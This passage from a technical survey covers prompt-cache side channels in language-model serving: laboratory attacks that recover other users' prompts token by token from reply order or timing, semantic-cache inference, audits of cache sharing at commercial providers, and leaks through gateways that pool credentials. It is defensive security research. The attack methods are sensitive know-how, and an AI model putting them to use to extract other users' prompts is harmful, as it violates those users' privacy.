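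Routing also causes cache misses. For one embedding model, served by both OpenAI and Azure, Gu and colleagues detected caching only after sending the first prompt 25 times, probably because requests went to different machines with separate caches. These measurements date from September and October 2024. At least five providers have since changed their systems or documentation, so the figures do not measure what one customer can learn about another today.

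A cache hit also saves less time on commercial hardware. In late 2026, Sun and Xiao compared the delay for long new prompts with the delay for 64-token prompts on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These requests did not hit a cache, but the extra delay for a long prompt roughly indicates how much time a hit on a text of that length could save.

| Service | Length of long prompt | Extra delay (median) | Advantage | Correct guesses |
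|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16,000 tokens | 40 ms | 0.12 | 56% |
| OpenAI | about 98,000 tokens | 381 ms | 0.79 | 90% |
| Gemini | about 16,000 tokens | 95 ms | 0.43 | 71% |
| Gemini | about 98,000 tokens | 759 ms | 0.99 | over 99% |
| Anthropic | about 16,000 tokens | 338 ms | 0.49 | 74% |
| Anthropic | about 98,000 tokens | 1,441 ms | 0.98 | 99% |

Processing about 16,000 tokens added only 40 milliseconds on OpenAI's service, while a cache hit on 2,119 tokens saved 117 milliseconds in Addagada's laboratory test on an A100. A result for short prefixes on one older GPU is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could detect on a large commercial service.

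The published figures also measure different things. An audit can send hundreds of new random prompts and test whether hits are faster on average, which reveals even a weak effect. An attacker usually has only one reading and must weigh it against how likely the guess was to be right.

Suppose one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, and timing classifies both hits and misses correctly 60% of the time. A reading that indicates a hit then raises the probability that the text is cached from 1% to only about 1.5%. Sun and Xiao put that probability at 62% or more with the far more accurate method in *Where the Savings Go*, which monitors other requests in the queue. If one candidate in 1,000 is cached, their lower bound falls to 14%.

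## Laboratory recovery of other users' prompts

The measurements so far mostly concern text that the attacker already has. For example, anyone with a copy of a public contract can send it to a server and try to tell whether another tenant recently did the same. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested for known documents this way on an application built on DeepSeek's service. Such a test gives a yes or no answer about one text. To recover a text they have never seen, attackers have to guess it and use the cache to check each guess.

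### Why guessing can work

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains V tokens and the unknown text is n tokens long. If an attacker could check only complete texts, the number of possibilities would be

V^n

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, note that vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, so even ten tokens allow 10^50 combinations. A prefix cache that matches token by token makes the search much smaller, because it can confirm the first token before the attacker knows the second. The attacker then needs at most

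V · n

guesses, or one million for ten tokens. The search grows in proportion to the length of the text, and not exponentially.

Most tokens need far fewer guesses than that, because a language model can rank the likely continuations. After "Imagine you are", the words "a" and "an" come near the top of the list. If r_i is the rank of the correct token at position i, the total number of guesses is

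r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

Predictable words cost almost nothing, and one rare name can cost more than the rest of the prompt.

Recovering a prompt token by token only works if the cache matches text in small units. With blocks of 16 tokens, a guess produces a hit only if all 16 are right, so the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with block size. The attacker also has to read nearly every result correctly, since one wrong token prevents all later matches. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the attacker cannot correct mistakes, the chance of getting 100 tokens right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 90% per step, it is less than one in 30,000.

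### Recovery from the order of replies

Wu and colleagues tested their attack, PROMPTPEEK, against a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, served by SGLang on a single A100 GPU. The victims' prompts came from three public collections: 180 templates from a prompt marketplace, 153 prompts that assign the model a role, and 1,000 short instructions. The attacker had the same access as an ordinary user, and they varied what the attacker knew in advance.

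| What the attacker knew | Success, including partial recovery | Average share of the text recovered | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template, but not the user's input | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The input and the answer, but not the template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |

The success rates overstate how well the attack worked because they include prompts it recovered only in part. They also weight the three collections equally. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of the 1,000 instructions but only 56 of the 180 marketplace prompts, which contained typos, emojis and irregular formatting.

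Recovering only part of a prompt can still do harm. The attack recovered the user's monthly income and a list of regular expenses from a long template for financial advice before it stopped.

The most quoted example is a health plan template with four blanks. The attacker, who knew the template, needed 60 requests to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height. This case was unusually easy. Recovering the inputs to the marketplace templates took 3,115 guesses on average. The counts for the three collections exclude supporting requests that the method needs, so the real traffic would have been many times higher.

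A few tokens accounted for most of the guesses. Over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. The hardest words to guess were often nouns tied to the user's secret, so the tokens an attacker most wants tend to take the most guesses.

In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of requests an attacker needs by training the guessing model on public medical and financial text. The trained model needed up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token than an untrained one, with the largest reduction on a set of financial questions. The attacker has to know the victims' field, as a dishonest employee at a hospital would. The training improves the guesses but does not make a cache hit easier to observe.

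Both attacks detect cache hits from the order of replies, which depended on SGLang's former default of serving the request with the longest cached prefix first. Later papers often describe PROMPTPEEK as an attack on the time to first token, as *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. This mistake matters because PROMPTPEEK's success doesn't show that timing alone would be enough to recover prompts.

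PROMPTPEEK also needed the victim's cache entry to stay in memory during the search. The length of the recovered prompts held steady with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, and fell sharply with more users. Entries survived longer with a Llama 3 model whose cache takes less memory, so the attack recovered all 153 role prompts completely. Newer models compress the cache further, and some providers keep it on disk for hours or days, so other users' traffic offers less protection than it did in these tests.

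Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's requests might reach a different machine from the victim's. The attack recovers whatever prompts are in the cache, so the attacker cannot choose a victim, although a known template or a name in the text may reveal whose prompts they are.

### Recovery from reply times

Song and colleagues measured the time to first token, so their attack did not require a scheduler that favours cached prompts. They tried to recover the hidden system prompt of a chatbot on a local network. The chatbot ran under a 2024 version of SGLang on a server with two A100 GPUs.

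Computing one token on a compressed model with 70 billion parameters was estimated to take about 0.45 milliseconds, and loading it from the cache almost no time. With a single reading, 88% of hits were identified and 10% of misses were mistaken for hits. With ten readings, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

Song and colleagues cleared the cache between readings to remove their own probes. This also removed the system prompt, but the chatbot added it back to the cache each time somebody used it. A private message sent only once would not return to the cache after being cleared.

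In the latest version of the paper, the attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy. Each recovered token took an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests, or about 20 requests per guess. Earlier versions give different figures, and Gu and colleagues cite an average of over 200 measurements per token.

The attack targeted 200 system prompts, and its 100 best results averaged only 11.58 tokens. The longest recovered piece was 81 tokens from the instructions of a travel-planning assistant, and took 10,260 requests. The 89% accuracy figure does not measure how much of each prompt the attack recovered.

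The search for the token at each position stopped after 80 wrong guesses. Song and colleagues conclude that the quality of the guesses limited the attack more than the timing did, even though they had trained the guessing model on other prompts from the same synthetic collection. They calculate that the requests for one token would have cost between 0.1 and 16 cents at commercial prices in March 2025, depending on the model. Price alone would have done little to deter an attack on a valuable prompt.

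Zheng and colleagues could not check single tokens in vLLM because it uses 16-token blocks. They instead checked one field at a time in a medical consultation form with six fields and a fixed template. The form could be completed in more than 2 × 10^42 ways, but records of real doctor-patient conversations showed which ages, diseases and symptoms tend to occur together.

The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases, the exact symptoms in 13.5%, and the complete input in 12.5%. In separate tests, the researchers could tell from timing which fields matched with at least 97% accuracy once they had collected enough samples. The low rate for symptoms therefore probably reflects the difficulty of guessing free text, as it did for Song and colleagues. Half of the test cases came from the set of conversations that the attacker had learned from, and GPT-4 wrote the other half.

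### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values, and returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and reuses the answer if

similarity(new question, stored question) ≥ τ

The threshold τ determines how close the two questions must be. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names AWS and Microsoft among the providers that have adopted this kind of cache. The attack in that paper makes the cache return a wrong answer to the victim, which compromises integrity rather than confidentiality.

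An attacker who probes a semantic cache does not need the victim's exact words. Hits and misses are also much easier to tell apart, because a hit returns an answer within milliseconds and a miss can take several seconds. But a hit shows only that somebody asked a similar question, so the attacker can test a suspected fact but does not recover the text of the prompt.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that a particular person was linked to a particular medical condition. They used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default settings, and cleared it after each round. The victim sent some questions about that person and condition, and others that matched only partly or not at all. Each additional trial used a differently worded question.

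| Victim's question | Reported as a match after one trial | After five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right person and right condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right person, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Different person, right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated question | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The paper gives average false-positive rates of 4.5% after one trial and 5.6% after five. Half of the false examples were unrelated questions, which are easy to reject, so these averages understate the risk of confusing two conditions of the same person.

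Suppose an attacker knows that Alice asked about some illness and thinks there is a 10% chance that it was heart disease. A match after one trial raises that chance to about 44%. A match after five trials raises it to only 41%, because the extra trials find more true matches but also produce more false ones. Either result would justify suspicion without establishing the diagnosis.

### Caches that reuse documents

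Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents related to a user's question and inserts them into the prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how well private text placed before a 300-token document hides that document in an ordinary prefix cache. A correct guess of the document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also knew everything before it. When the attacker did not, a correct guess saved 0.06 milliseconds, which was too little to distinguish from noise.

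Some newer caches can reuse a document's stored keys and values even when the text before it has changed. They recompute the keys and values for part of the text to fit the new context, and the amount of recomputation affects the reply time. Sun, Liu and colleagues attacked one such cache, LMCache, running with vLLM. They report succeeding in all 50 tests on hidden templates and all 15 on users' private text, with reply times typically differing by about 104 milliseconds between right and wrong guesses.

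These tests were much easier than recovering a real prompt. Each target was only ten tokens long, and the attacker chose each token from a list of 21 candidates that always included the right one. The reported 63 requests per token came from making three requests for each candidate. The results support the claim that the cache can confirm a correct guess, but they do not show that an attacker would think of that guess. The researchers expect that free text would require lists of 100 candidates or more.

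They also filled in a blank in a known template in all 30 tests on each of two models. But they attribute the time difference in that case to the prompt matching the victim's text exactly from the beginning. An ordinary prefix cache would leak in the same way, so this result provides little evidence about the newer type.

*HijackKV* (2026) examines how an attacker can also exploit cache reuse at any position to change the answers other users receive.

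### Rebuilding text from stolen cache data

The attackers described so far see only the server's replies. An attacker who stole the stored keys and values would have a far easier task. A model computes the same keys and values whenever it reads the same text, so a thief with a copy of the model could check guesses offline, without network delay or request limits. *HijackKV* mentions work by Luo and colleagues that examined three kinds of attack on the cache's privacy and identified the cache as critical to protecting users. Ordinary requests do not give a customer access to this data, so a thief would have to get into the server's memory, the disks that hold older entries, or the connections between machines. A cache salt would not protect the stolen data, because it does not encrypt the cache's contents.

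### Why the same approach failed on commercial services

Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from commercial services but failed. In audits in autumn 2024, they could often detect that a service had cached a long beginning shared between prompts. But recovering a prompt requires determining at every step whether the cache holds one additional token, and in preliminary experiments they could not do this reliably. Their own probes also left cache entries that interfered with repeated measurements.

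They also doubted that the simulated attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* posed a practical threat at the time. The attack ran locally without network delay, used knowledge of how the victims' prompts were distributed, and depended on clearing the cache. They did not rule out extraction, and expected it to be easier where a known template has blanks for personal information. The laboratory results support this, because attacks on such templates needed the least guesswork.

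Noise is probably the hardest of these obstacles to overcome by persistence alone. The signal from one token in Song and colleagues' experiment was about 0.45 milliseconds. In Sun and Xiao's tests on a server at up to half of its capacity, random variation in the time to first token was 43 to 91 milliseconds. Even with the lower figure, an attacker would need to average about

(43 / 0.45)² ≈ 9,100

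readings to make the error as small as the signal. The two experiments used different models, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how much the result depended on a quiet server. Pennas and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating such leaks as equally exploitable everywhere.

Clearing the cache would be difficult on a large service. Song and colleagues did not attempt it on commercial systems because it could have disturbed other customers. An attacker who can't clear the cache has to wait for each probe's own entry to expire before testing the same guess again. Testing a guess ten times would require nine waits, or 45 minutes with the five-minute lifetime common in 2024. On OpenAI's newer models, where entries last at least 30 minutes, the waits would take at least four and a half hours. The victim's entry would usually expire too, unless the victim or an application kept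 sending the same text.

The attackers also had unusually good information about what to guess. Song and colleagues took the victims' prompts and the training data from the same collection, and Wu and colleagues let the attacker generate guesses with the same model the server ran. A real attacker might have similar information about a popular template or a hospital's routine questions, but not about an arbitrary private conversation.

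Scoring can also inflate the results. Addagada audited language models that judged whether attacks had succeeded and found that they were right only about 40% of the time. Addagada then replaced them with fixed measures, such as exact token overlap.

Changes to the large services have since made token-by-token recovery harder. Where a service saves prefixes only at breakpoints, an attacker has to guess everything up to the next breakpoint before getting any confirmation. The defence Song and colleagues proposed, sharing only several tokens at a time, applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

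Some of the signals described earlier, particularly cached-token counts, are much clearer than the timings Gu and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues have since demonstrated limited prompt recovery through a production gateway, so the 2024 failure does not show that recovery would fail on every service.

The laboratory conditions most closely resemble a server that one company runs for its own staff. Such a server may have little traffic, a fast local network, and many users filling in the same templates. Addagada's measurements show that the timing gap persisted in vLLM 0.26.0 in 2026, so the company itself has to make sure the server keeps users' cache entries separate.

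## Audits of commercial model services

Outside auditors cannot inspect a provider's cache, so they open accounts and compare response times. A faster reply to repeated text shows that a service caches prompts. To show that customers share the cache, an auditor has to send text from one customer's account, then send the same text from another's and get a faster reply. Song and colleagues surveyed commercial services in August 2024, but their table does not establish sharing between customers. Gu and colleagues tested directly for sharing in September and October 2024.

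### The audit as a statistical test

Gu and colleagues controlled both the victim's and the attacker's accounts. For one set of measurements, the victim's account sent a new random prompt, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same beginning, which could hit the cache if the two accounts shared one. For the other set, the attacker's account sent an entirely new prompt, which could not hit the cache. Each test compared 250 response times from each set, collected in random order so that changes in load would affect both sets alike.

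The null hypothesis was that the service stored nothing about the victim's prompt that affected how fast it answered the attacker. If that is true, both sets come from one distribution and differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues measured the difference with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how many replies in each set have arrived by any given time:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

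Here F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits answered within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for misses. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is useful because a few replies usually take far longer than the rest. With 250 measurements in each set, the probability of a gap of at least D arising by chance is roughly

p ≈ exp(−250 · D²)

They reported caching only if p was below 10^-8, and lowered the threshold further when they ran several tests on one service. A p of 10^-8 requires a D of about 0.27. This means that at some moment, the share of possible hits that have arrived must exceed the share of misses by about 27 percentage points, for example 77% to 50%.

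Many fields accept a significance threshold of 0.05. Gu and colleagues tested 22 models, so at that level they could expect about one false alarm even if no service had a cache. A false alarm would mean wrongly telling a company that it exposes its customers' prompts. Fahey, who later used the same threshold as Gu and colleagues, explains that it minimizes false positives despite noise in network timing.

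The strict threshold made the audit less sensitive. An attacker who counts every reply faster than some cutoff as a hit has an advantage of at most D. The audit would therefore usually miss a service where that advantage was below about 0.27, which corresponds to 64% correct guesses. The unprotected clusters that Sun and Xiao built, with an advantage of 0.17 to 0.22, would probably have passed the audit, so a negative result does not show that a service keeps its customers' caches apart.

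### Results from September and October 2024

Gu and colleagues began with the easiest case, in which one user sends the same prompt repeatedly. If they detected caching, they tested prompts with the same beginning but different endings, first from one user, then from two users in one organization, and finally from unrelated customers. The prompts were 5,000 tokens long, and in the later tests the first 95% matched, so the results concern long matches. A single test on a chat model cost at most $8.44.

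They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and global sharing at seven.

| Service | Model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | global | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | global | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | global | 0.84 |
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | global | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | global | 0.78 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | global | 0.77 |
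| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | global | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | one organization | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | one organization | 0.79 |

OpenAI and Azure are among the seven providers only because of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The other five shared cached prompts for a chat model. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the audit found sharing within an organization but not beyond it. Both companies' documentation described this arrangement, which is good evidence that the audit's method worked.

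Average precision was mostly near 0.8. The fastest replies were almost always hits, but many other hits were no faster than a typical miss. Some of the possible hits must have been misses, because the attacker's request reached a machine that did not hold the prompt. On Replicate, however, every possible hit was faster than every miss, since its p-value of 8.6 × 10^-150 is the smallest that two sets of 250 timings can produce.

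Routing could easily have hidden global cache sharing at four of the seven providers. The test detected it at the other three when the victim sent each prompt only once, but at these four only after the victim had repeated the prompt.

The timing test also missed DeepSeek's cache, which only the token counts revealed. The counts also confirmed that different users did not share entries. When DeepSeek introduced the cache in August 2024, it advertised a speedup from 13 seconds to half a second for a 128,000-token prompt (DeepSeek, 2024). The timing test may still have missed the cache because, at that rate, a 5,000-token prompt would take only about half a second to process without it, and reading the stored data from disk could use up much of the time saved.

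A positive result did not mean that anyone had exploited the sharing, and Gu and colleagues tried to extract unknown prompts and failed. They disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, where they detected no caching. They tested Together AI with the same procedure as the other providers, and the company had no influence on the work.

### What timing revealed about an embedding model

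OpenAI had not published the architecture of text-embedding-3-small. Unlike chat models, embedding models are often encoders, which can't reuse the computation for a shared prefix when the rest of the input differs.

OpenAI's embedding model answered faster when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. Gu and colleagues checked that the embedding changed when the ending did, which ruled out the possibility that the service had returned a stored result for a similar text. They concluded that the model was decoder-only, assuming that it was a transformer, the standard type of language model. The result itself shows only that the model's tokens did not draw on later ones.

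The embeddings contained a second sign of a hit. When the researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly, the numbers in most of the unusually fast replies differed from the usual ones by about 0.0001 or less in each position. The researchers suggest that the service stored its keys and values at lower precision than it used when computing them. A customer could therefore recognize many hits from the embeddings themselves, without measuring response times.

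Separating customers' caches would not have protected the model's architecture, because OpenAI's caching of a single user's prompts was enough to reveal it. A provider that wants to keep its architecture secret would have to turn caching off or delay responses that use the cache. The leak affects the provider's trade secrets but not its customers' privacy.

### Repairs and current cache domains

Gu and colleagues reported their findings in October 2024 to every provider where they had detected caching, and waited more than 60 days before publishing. They know of at least five that made changes. OpenAI ended global sharing for its embedding model before the paper appeared. The paper does not name the other four. They may not all have stopped sharing caches, since the changes included updates to documentation.

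Other services introduced caching after the audit. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, showed no caching in autumn 2024. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces general availability of prompt caching* (2025), Amazon previewed the feature at its re:Invent 2024 conference and released it fully in April 2025. Google turned on automatic caching for its Gemini 2.5 models in May 2025. The audit's negative results for these companies are therefore out of date, as are its positive results for others.

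Gu and colleagues also urged providers to publish who shares a cache with whom, so that a company could, for example, put groups of employees into separate organizations. Most large providers now publish this. The table lists the limits on cache sharing given in their documentation in late 2026.

| Service | Who can share cache entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | users in one organization, within one processing region |
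| Claude through Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | users in one workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, or on Google Cloud when managed by Google | users in one organization |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | users in one project |
| DeepSeek | users of one account |

Anthropic now separates caches on its own service by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, so they are more separate than Gu and colleagues found in 2024. The rows for Bedrock and for Claude on Google Cloud also follow Anthropic's description. AWS itself describes the cache as specific to a customer's account, and Google Cloud has described Claude caches as unique to a project, which would be narrower than an organization. Under either description, unrelated customers do not share entries.

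Two providers also give businesses an optional way to separate their own customers. OpenAI accepts a different cache key for each customer or user, and recommends this to help prevent them from probing for one another's prompts. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes a similar user identifier that isolates the KV cache.

### Direct tests in late 2025

Fahey tested cache separation between accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. The tests were a control for a study of gateways, where the results were different. They closely followed the method of the 2024 audit but used slightly shorter prompts of 4,096 tokens. For each provider, Fahey ran one test within a single account, where cache hits should occur, and one between two accounts.

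| Provider | Within one account | Between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | token counts showed hits; timing did not (p = 0.13) | no cached tokens; p = 0.69 |
| Groq | token counts and timing both showed caching | no cached tokens; p = 0.0083 |
| Fireworks | timing showed caching (p = 4 × 10^-11) | p = 0.61; no counts available |

Fahey concluded that all three services kept accounts separate, but the evidence differs between them. At OpenAI, timing could not detect cache hits even within one account, so the high p-value between accounts is weak evidence that accounts were separate. The token counts are much better evidence because they showed hits within an account and none between accounts.

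The later Fireworks result depends on timing alone. Timing clearly detected caching within one account, so its failure to detect caching between accounts is evidence that they did not share a cache. In the 2024 audit, Fireworks shared its cache globally (p ≈ 10^-16). The later test used a different model, but the change is still the clearest outside evidence that a provider stopped sharing its cache between accounts.

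Groq's result is less clear. Fahey's text gives p-values between 0.13 and 0.69 for the tests between accounts, but the results list 0.0083 for Groq, where possible hits took 0.292 seconds on average and misses took 0.432. At an ordinary significance threshold, that p-value would indicate cache sharing between accounts. However, Groq reported no cached tokens in these tests, though it did report them for hits within one account. Its response times were also erratic, and hits within one account were slower than misses. A real leak is therefore unlikely, though this test alone does not exclude one.

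These tests covered one model at each of three providers. They did not include Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate, all of which shared caches globally in 2024.

No outside test can distinguish separate caches from a shared cache whose hits the provider hides, for example by delaying the reply and reporting no cached tokens. Both can protect equally well against other customers. They differ in how well they protect against someone who breaks into the server, but an audit of response times does not address that risk.

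### Whether one customer's work slows down another's

Fahey and Gu and colleagues timed the request that might hit the cache. In the laboratory, a hit was far easier to detect by timing the requests waiting behind it. Giving each account its own cache would remove this signal between accounts, but it would remain a concern for users who share an account and for customers of a provider that shares its cache and hides the hits. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao reported tests of whether such a signal could be detected on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services.

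They defined load visibility, Λ, as the advantage with which a customer can tell from the timing of their own requests whether somebody else's request is present. The advantage in telling a hit from a miss is then limited by

advantage ≤ Λ_hit + Λ_miss

This holds because the two situations cannot differ much from each other if neither differs noticeably from a third, in which the other request is absent.

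Sun and Xiao's test needs no cache hits. They sent either a very long new prompt or one of 64 tokens, and timed other short requests sent at about the same moment. Processing the long prompt takes at least as much work as a cache hit could save. If the long prompt has no visible effect on the other requests, a cache hit that would affect them in the same way should have none either.

The upper limits on the advantage, at 95% confidence, were low:

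| Service | Long prompt | From one other request | From a group of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,000 tokens | 0.035 | 0.148 |

All of these values were within the range expected from measurement noise alone. The long prompts did create substantial work. On Anthropic's service, a long prompt took about 1.4 seconds longer than a short one, but delayed the other requests by at most about 8 milliseconds on average.

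For a single request, doubling the highest limit gives an advantage of 0.074 in detecting a hit, or fewer than 54% of guesses correct. The limits for groups are looser. The limit for Gemini would allow an advantage of about 0.3, or 65% of guesses correct, mainly because the test had only about 200 trials of each kind. The results rule out a signal as strong as the one in the laboratory, but not a weak one.

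Sun and Xiao sent the other requests either from the same account as the long prompt or from a different workspace, project or organization. In further tests, all the requests shared a cached beginning, which could bring them to the same machine. Sun and Xiao found no effect in any of these tests. They used only their own accounts and new random text, and did not look for cache hits between accounts, so the tests do not show whether the providers keep accounts' caches separate.

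The laboratory attack required the short requests to run alongside the long one. Sun and Xiao could not tell how often that happened here, because the providers decide which machine handles each request. An attacker who found a reliable way to reach the victim's machine, or who timed requests more precisely, might learn more than Sun and Xiao did. A provider could change its routing or scheduling at any time, but customers can repeat the test, and the main runs cost about $141 at list prices.

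## Gateways and applications that pool customers behind one account

The large providers separate caches by organization, workspace, project or account. This protects a customer only if nobody else's requests arrive under the same credential, but many people don't deal with a provider directly. Some use an application whose developer holds a single account. Others use a gateway, a service that forwards many customers' requests to model providers, often under its own account. When it does, the provider sees one credential and treats all the requests as coming from one trusted customer, even though the gateway gives each customer a separate login and bill.

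### A document test on one application's account

In 2024, Song and colleagues built and tested a service that summarized PDF files with a DeepSeek model. The service followed DeepSeek's guidelines and sent every user's file through the same DeepSeek account. The attacker was an ordinary user of the service with a list of 200 documents, who wanted to know which of them the victim had uploaded.

The documents were about 12,000, 18,000 or 24,000 tokens long. Replies took noticeably longer for longer documents unless the document was already cached, in which case they were fast at every length. The victim uploaded 100 documents from the list and 100 others, and the attacker used the response time for each document on the list to judge whether the victim had uploaded it. Over five repetitions, the attack averaged 89% accuracy, with 5% false positives. Gu and colleagues had found no timing difference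 at DeepSeek with 5,000-token prompts, so the attack probably worked because the documents were longer.

The attacker already had the documents and learned only that somebody had used them. That can still be valuable. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads reveal that it is working on a merger. But suppose there is only a 1% chance that the firm uploaded a certain document, and take 89% as the share of uploaded documents that the attack recognizes. A positive result then raises the chance only to

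0.89 × 0.01 / (0.89 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

DeepSeek did not share caches between accounts, so the leak came from putting all users behind one account. An application that pools its users this way still has this problem if it does not use DeepSeek's optional user identifier.

### Three providers through OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a gateway, reported more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users in 2026. Fahey tested whether OpenRouter customers could detect one another's prompts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. The direct tests of these providers had found no convincing sign of sharing between accounts.

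Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Fahey repeated the tests through OpenRouter in two ways. The first used OpenRouter's default setup, which forwards requests under its own credentials. The second used keys that customers supply for a provider, so that their requests run under their own accounts there. The table shows the results for two different OpenRouter customers, with 250 pairs of requests per test. A hit means the provider reported more than 90% of the shared beginning as cached.

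| Provider | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | hits in all reported counts; timing p = 0.0017 | no hits; timing p = 0.69 |
| Fireworks | no counts; timing p = 4 × 10^-15 | no hits; timing p = 0.61 |
| OpenAI | hits in 4.8% of requests; timing p = 0.61 | no hits; timing p = 0.16 |

The evidence is strong for Groq and Fireworks. For OpenAI, 4.8% is only about 12 requests, and Fahey's rule for detecting caching from counts required hits in more than half of requests. But the prompts were long random strings, so accidental matches are practically impossible, and even a dozen hits indicate some sharing. Fahey does not explain the low rate. OpenAI may have sent many of the requests to machines that did not hold the cached entry, or OpenRouter may have used several OpenAI accounts.

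When customers used their own keys, caching still worked within each account, so a broken cache does not explain the lack of hits between accounts. Fahey concluded that the shared credentials caused the leak. Sun and colleagues point out that using a customer's own key can also change the route, the scheduling and the pool of machines. The comparison therefore shows that OpenRouter's default arrangement leaked, but not which part of it caused the leak.

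### What gateway software does by default

In *KeyPooling*, Sun and colleagues tested five open-source projects that gateways run: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. Some of this software is popular with companies that resell model access at a discount. Willison (2026) describes resellers that pool credentials from many sources, mostly with NewAPI or its predecessor, One API.

An operator can configure any of the five gateways to use a separate provider credential for each customer. By default, the gateways select a credential by model, group, provider or route, regardless of which customer sent the request.

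Buying more credentials does not solve the problem. Three of the five gateways choose a new credential for every request, so one customer's prompts gradually enter the cache of every credential in the pool. NewAPI can also undo a separation that an operator has built from priority levels, because it retries failed requests at a lower level.

For each gateway, the researchers created two customers who shared one provider credential. They counted a leak only if the second customer's request showed cached tokens and an unrelated new prompt showed none. The first customer also had to get a cache hit when repeating the original text, which confirmed that the provider had cached it. The researchers recorded traffic between the gateway and the provider to check that every request reached the provider, which ruled out answers stored by the gateway itself.

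All five gateways leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The second customer's request reported 1,408 cached tokens with OpenAI and between 1,066 and 1,074 with Anthropic.

These texts exceeded the providers' minimum length for caching. Private prompts are often shorter, but coding agents put long public instructions before the user's text. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published sets of instructions for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each had at least 1,559 tokens that stay the same on every run, so the minimum length does little to protect the agents' users.

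### Leaks on gateways in public use

The researchers also tested gateways run by others for leaks. They found four suitable deployments of the tested software, two of NewAPI and two of Sub2API. Both Sub2API deployments leaked, but in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid tests. One NewAPI deployment leaked, and the other showed no leak in one direction and an unclear result in the other. Two more gateways, running software the researchers could not identify, leaked in both directions.

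The researchers chose the OpenRouter models before seeing any results. They took every eligible closed chat model that appeared in OpenRouter's daily list of the 50 most used models between July 26 and August 1, 2026. This gave 28 model labels, the names under which OpenRouter offers its models.

| Result between two OpenRouter accounts | Model labels |
|---|---|
| Leak on at least one route | 12 |
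| No leak on the tested route | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 labels with a leak carried 33.7% of the tokens processed by the eligible models and 7.1% of all tokens on OpenRouter. These percentages measure how popular the models were, not how much traffic was exposed, because a model can have several routes and was counted if even one leaked. The tests also used only one pair of accounts, and another pair might have drawn different credentials from the pool.

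The inconclusive results do not show that the other models were safe, because in those tests the researchers either could not confirm that the provider had cached the text or could not compare the requests because routing or accounting differed. Of the 13 labels with a clear result, 12 leaked. The tests took place about eight months after Fahey's, so sharing between OpenRouter's customers had not ended by then.

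### Locating the cause

A leak through a gateway could also come from a provider that shares its cache with everyone, as several did in 2024. Sun and colleagues tested for this on one OpenRouter route with two customers. When both used OpenRouter's credentials, one customer's request hit the other's cache entry in all five trials. When they used their own keys, this happened in none of the five trials, although each customer could still reuse their own entries. A cache shared with everyone would have produced hits between customers in both cases.

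To find out which part of a request determined the cache domain, the researchers kept the text, timing and model the same and changed one thing at a time. They did this directly at a provider they call Provider A, using two settings. One was the provider account. The other was a namespace, a value in the request that affected which cache entries it could reuse. They assigned 15 trials at random:

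| Provider account | Namespace | Trials with a hit between customers |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 5 of 5 |
| same | different | 0 of 5 |
| different | same | 0 of 5 |

Changing either setting was enough to separate the customers. If a setting had no effect, the probability of so complete a split between two groups of five would be

2 / C(10, 5) = 2 / 252 ≈ 0.008

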